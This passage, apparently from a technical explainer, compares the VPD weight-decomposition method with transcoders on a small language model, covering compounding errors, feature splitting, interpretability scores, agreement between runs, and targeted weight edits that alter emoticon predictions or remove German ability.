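A replacement that behaved exactly like the original MLP would do equally well in all three. The table gives the increase in loss for ordinary transcoders and for VPD:

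| Method | In the setting used for training | In another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 on inputs with errors |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three settings | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three settings |

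VPD no longer does better in every test. On clean inputs, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raise the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when the inputs to the same kind of transcoder contain errors from earlier replacements, the loss rises by 2.9 or more. An increase of 2.9 divides the typical probability of the right token by about 18, compared with 1.5 for an increase of 0.42. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern.

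With VPD, replacing one MLP degrades performance about as much as replacing all four. Its errors therefore don't build up from layer to layer, but even one replacement degrades performance substantially. Transcoders trained to replace a single MLP cause less than half as much degradation or, at worst, a little more than half.

The VPD figures are also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above zero in all 24 matrices, including the attention matrices, the loss rose by 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94. One would expect replacing the MLPs alone to raise the loss by less than that, not more. Small differences between VPD and the transcoders are therefore weak evidence, but this discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between 0.42 and 2.9.

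An increase of 0.23 is not trivial either, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

### Why VPD is more stable

Bushnaq and colleagues think that transcoders trained on inputs with errors learn to correct each other. Suppose the layer 0 transcoder always writes some signal at 80% of its proper strength. The layer 1 transcoder can learn to improve the final output by adding the missing 20%, a correction the original MLP never made. It still adds the 20% on clean inputs, which makes the signal too strong.

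VPD is less able to make such corrections because its subcomponents act through the original neurons. With every subcomponent and the remainder in place, the layer is exactly the original MLP on any input, whereas a transcoder has no setting that recovers it. Removing subcomponents makes the layer differ from the original, but it still uses parts of the same computation.

VPD's stability may come as much from its training as from its use of the original neurons. Its masks partly remove random subcomponents from random sets of matrices, so the remaining subcomponents have to work with many kinds of faulty input. Each transcoder was trained in only one of the three settings. Training a transcoder on a mixture of all three would help to show how much of VPD's stability comes from using the original neurons.

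Neither explanation depends on splitting W_in from W_out. An APD component spans both matrices, but it also works through the original neurons, and one could train it with the same masks. The stability is therefore evidence for decomposing the weights, but not for decomposing the two matrices separately.

### Whether larger decompositions split features

A transcoder with more latents often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In the extreme, it could give each training example its own latent, which would reveal nothing general about the model.

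The toy model with a hidden identity matrix suggested that weight decompositions resist this. Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether the same holds in their language model by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of starting pieces, a range of about 19,000 to 156,000. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 live pieces and about the same sparsity and accuracy. By contrast, transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents kept nearly all of them in use.

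They then looked for units that had split. For each unit in a smaller decomposition, they counted the units in a larger one whose write vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) In the small ordinary transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the large one. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7% of units had more than one match in the largest run.

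This second test is weaker evidence than the first. A unit with no match in the larger decomposition also counts as not having split, and VPD's write vectors generally match poorly between runs. Some of the 97.3% may therefore be units that the larger run didn't find again.

The test also compares only write vectors, which puts joined units at a disadvantage. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to a question about France's capital and to one about the Eiffel Tower. A larger transcoder might have a latent for each question, with different read directions and almost the same write direction. The test would count these latents as a split feature, although they activate on different questions. VPD could use two input-side pieces and one output-side piece, and the test would include only the output-side piece. Comparing read directions as well would show how much of the 57.0% is real splitting.

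The steady number of live pieces doesn't have these problems. It is good evidence that VPD stops adding pieces when it has spare capacity, at least in this model.

### Whether the units make sense to a reader

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the intruder test, in which a language model picks out the odd text. When they counted a VPD subcomponent as active only if its importance exceeded 0.1, VPD scored close to transcoders trained layer by layer and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

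VPD scored much worse without that threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues defend the threshold by showing that also removing the pieces below it raises the decomposed model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

The test measures when a unit is active but not what effect it then has. For a transcoder latent, a clear set of texts shows what triggers a fixed write direction. For an output-side subcomponent, it shows when the model's output depends on that subcomponent, but not which input-side subcomponents drive it. Two units with equal scores therefore may not be explained equally completely.

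Cao and colleagues appear to have made the only comparison from outside VPD's team. They found VPD's intruder scores at or near chance in two larger models, but they were promoting a rival method and compared the methods only on single matrices. VPD's good scores come from its own team's tests on a small model. A test by a third group, with whole-MLP transcoders on a larger model, would be more informative than either team's results.

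A reader of VPD's announcement raised a different objection, which also applies to transcoders. Both methods favor units that are active on few tokens, but the most important circuits may be useful on many. The reader gave the example of a circuit that helps a deceptive character avoid getting caught. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can also find pieces the model uses almost everywhere, such as the query and key pieces that direct attention to recent tokens. Those two pieces are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions.

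### Whether two runs find the same units

If a decomposition finds a model's real mechanisms, one might expect a second run from a different random starting point to find them again. For each unit in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the most similar unit in another and averaged these best similarities:

| Units compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
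| Whole VPD pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD pieces grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Ordinary transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

VPD's agreement is much higher than chance. Before training, the best matches average 0.13 for single vectors and 0.01 for whole pieces. But VPD's agreement is far below that of transcoders trained layer by layer.

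The score of 0.28 for whole pieces is low because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their write vectors and their read vectors. If both vectors match at about 0.5, the whole pieces match at about 0.25. The score therefore doesn't suggest that different runs combine the same vectors in different ways. Bushnaq and colleagues compare transcoder latents with VPD's single vectors, which is more favorable to VPD than a comparison with whole pieces.

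Transcoders join the two sides, yet when trained on the final output they agree no better than VPD's single vectors, so splitting the sides is not the obvious cause of the disagreement. Many different sets of units can produce the same final output. Training a transcoder on each MLP's output allows fewer sets, because the transcoder also has to reproduce activity that doesn't affect the prediction.

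The score for grouped components is more troubling, because grouping raises it only from 0.28 to 0.32 in the language model. If different runs had found the same mechanisms and only divided them differently, recombining the pieces should have restored most of the agreement. In the compressed-computation model, for example, the 50 pieces of W_out were arbitrary but always summed to the same matrix. The grouping method may be at fault, since it merges pieces partly at random and Bushnaq and colleagues did little to tune it. The runs may also have found different mechanisms.

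With agreement this low, a pair such as up:327 and down:3473 can be considered at most part of one working description of the model's mechanism for "princess", not the only correct one. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition has to exist. Neural networks can often reach the same result in many ways, and there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions.

Removing down:1414 from the original weights makes the closing angle bracket much less likely, and this holds even if another run never finds that subcomponent. The claims that down:1414 is a natural unit and that up:2565 and up:1051 are its natural partners depend much more on the run. Finding the same links in several runs would strengthen them.

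A method can find the same misleading units every time, so high agreement doesn't prove that the units are accurate either. The transcoders with the highest agreement are the kind that did worse than VPD in the first loss comparison.

### Editing only the write direction

Splitting the two sides is useful when a researcher wants to change what a model does in a situation but not how it recognizes that situation. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";D". They wanted the model to predict "o" after the eyes, so that every emoticon became a surprised face.

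The difficulty is that a colon is usually not part of an emoticon, so the edit must not apply to every colon. In the W_out of layer 2, they found six pieces that are important on the first characters of emoticons and rarely anywhere else. They chose one of these, down:2359, and kept its read vector q. They replaced its write vector p with a multiple of the direction that makes "o" more likely:

W_out′ = W_out − (p + αô) qᵀ

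Here ô is the direction for "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula removes the old piece p qᵀ and adds a new one, −αô qᵀ. The minus sign cancels the negative sign of q's reading on emoticons. If the reading is −5 and α is 3, the layer adds 15 ô.

The edit requires neither training nor knowing which input-side pieces drive down:2359. W_in and the neurons work as before, and q still picks out the same pattern. Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same property when they swapped "np" and "pd". One could also change a transcoder latent's write direction, but that would edit the transcoder, not the model.

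Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. They applied LoRA to the same W_out and trained it to predict "o" after the eyes of an emoticon while changing nearby predictions as little as possible. The manual edit is also a low-rank change to W_out, but VPD supplies its read direction and the researchers choose its write direction, whereas LoRA learns both.

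Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and separately on all text where down:2359 isn't important. A LoRA trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons, where it had trained, but not in the rest of the text. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects in both places. Goodfire acknowledges that the edit doesn't match fine-tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment very preliminary and say they picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with those.

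Some side effects probably come from the separate output half. Unlike a transcoder latent, an output-side piece has no threshold of its own, so it writes something whenever q·h is nonzero, where h is the neurons' activations. If q·h is 0.2 on some ordinary word, the edited piece adds −0.6 ô there. VPD had tested that the model tolerates any fraction of the old piece on such words, but not that it tolerates a strong new write direction. The edited signal also passes through layer 3, which may respond in unintended ways.

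The edit would be riskier on an output half that several mechanisms share. If the model uses one output-side piece for "Paris" to answer many questions, rewriting that piece changes all of those answers. To change only the answer about France's capital, a researcher would have to edit the input side, and the new pattern on the neurons would still have to pass through their gates.

### Rescaling a whole piece

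*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later Goodfire post, uses the same model and decomposition for a simpler edit, meant to destroy the model's ability to predict German without harming its English. The only trainable number was the strength of one piece of the value matrix in layer 3's attention. That piece's label mentions only German.

The edit took about four tokens of German training text, compared with 32 for LoRAs applied to every matrix. By then, the model predicted German no better than if it gave every token the same probability, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. The post notes that this comparison favors the edit, because VPD and the labeling had already used a lot of German text to find the piece.

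Training protected only English, yet the edit left French and Spanish almost unharmed, while the LoRAs often damaged both. A LoRA restricted to the same value matrix also damaged them, so choosing the right matrix wasn't enough. The edit harmed Italian, however, and the texts that activate the piece showed that its label was too narrow.

An earlier version rescaled 16 pieces and often destroyed performance in the other languages as well. Most of the 16 had labels about foreign text in general, and dropping those pieces solved most of the problem. The labels were good enough for diagnosing the problem, even though they missed the link to Italian.

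A commenter on the post asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done just as well. The post's author replied that this is hard to test, because an autoencoder's directions describe activations and don't correspond to any particular change in the weights. A transcoder has the same problem, so these edits show what weight subcomponents can do, but not that they work better than transcoder latents.
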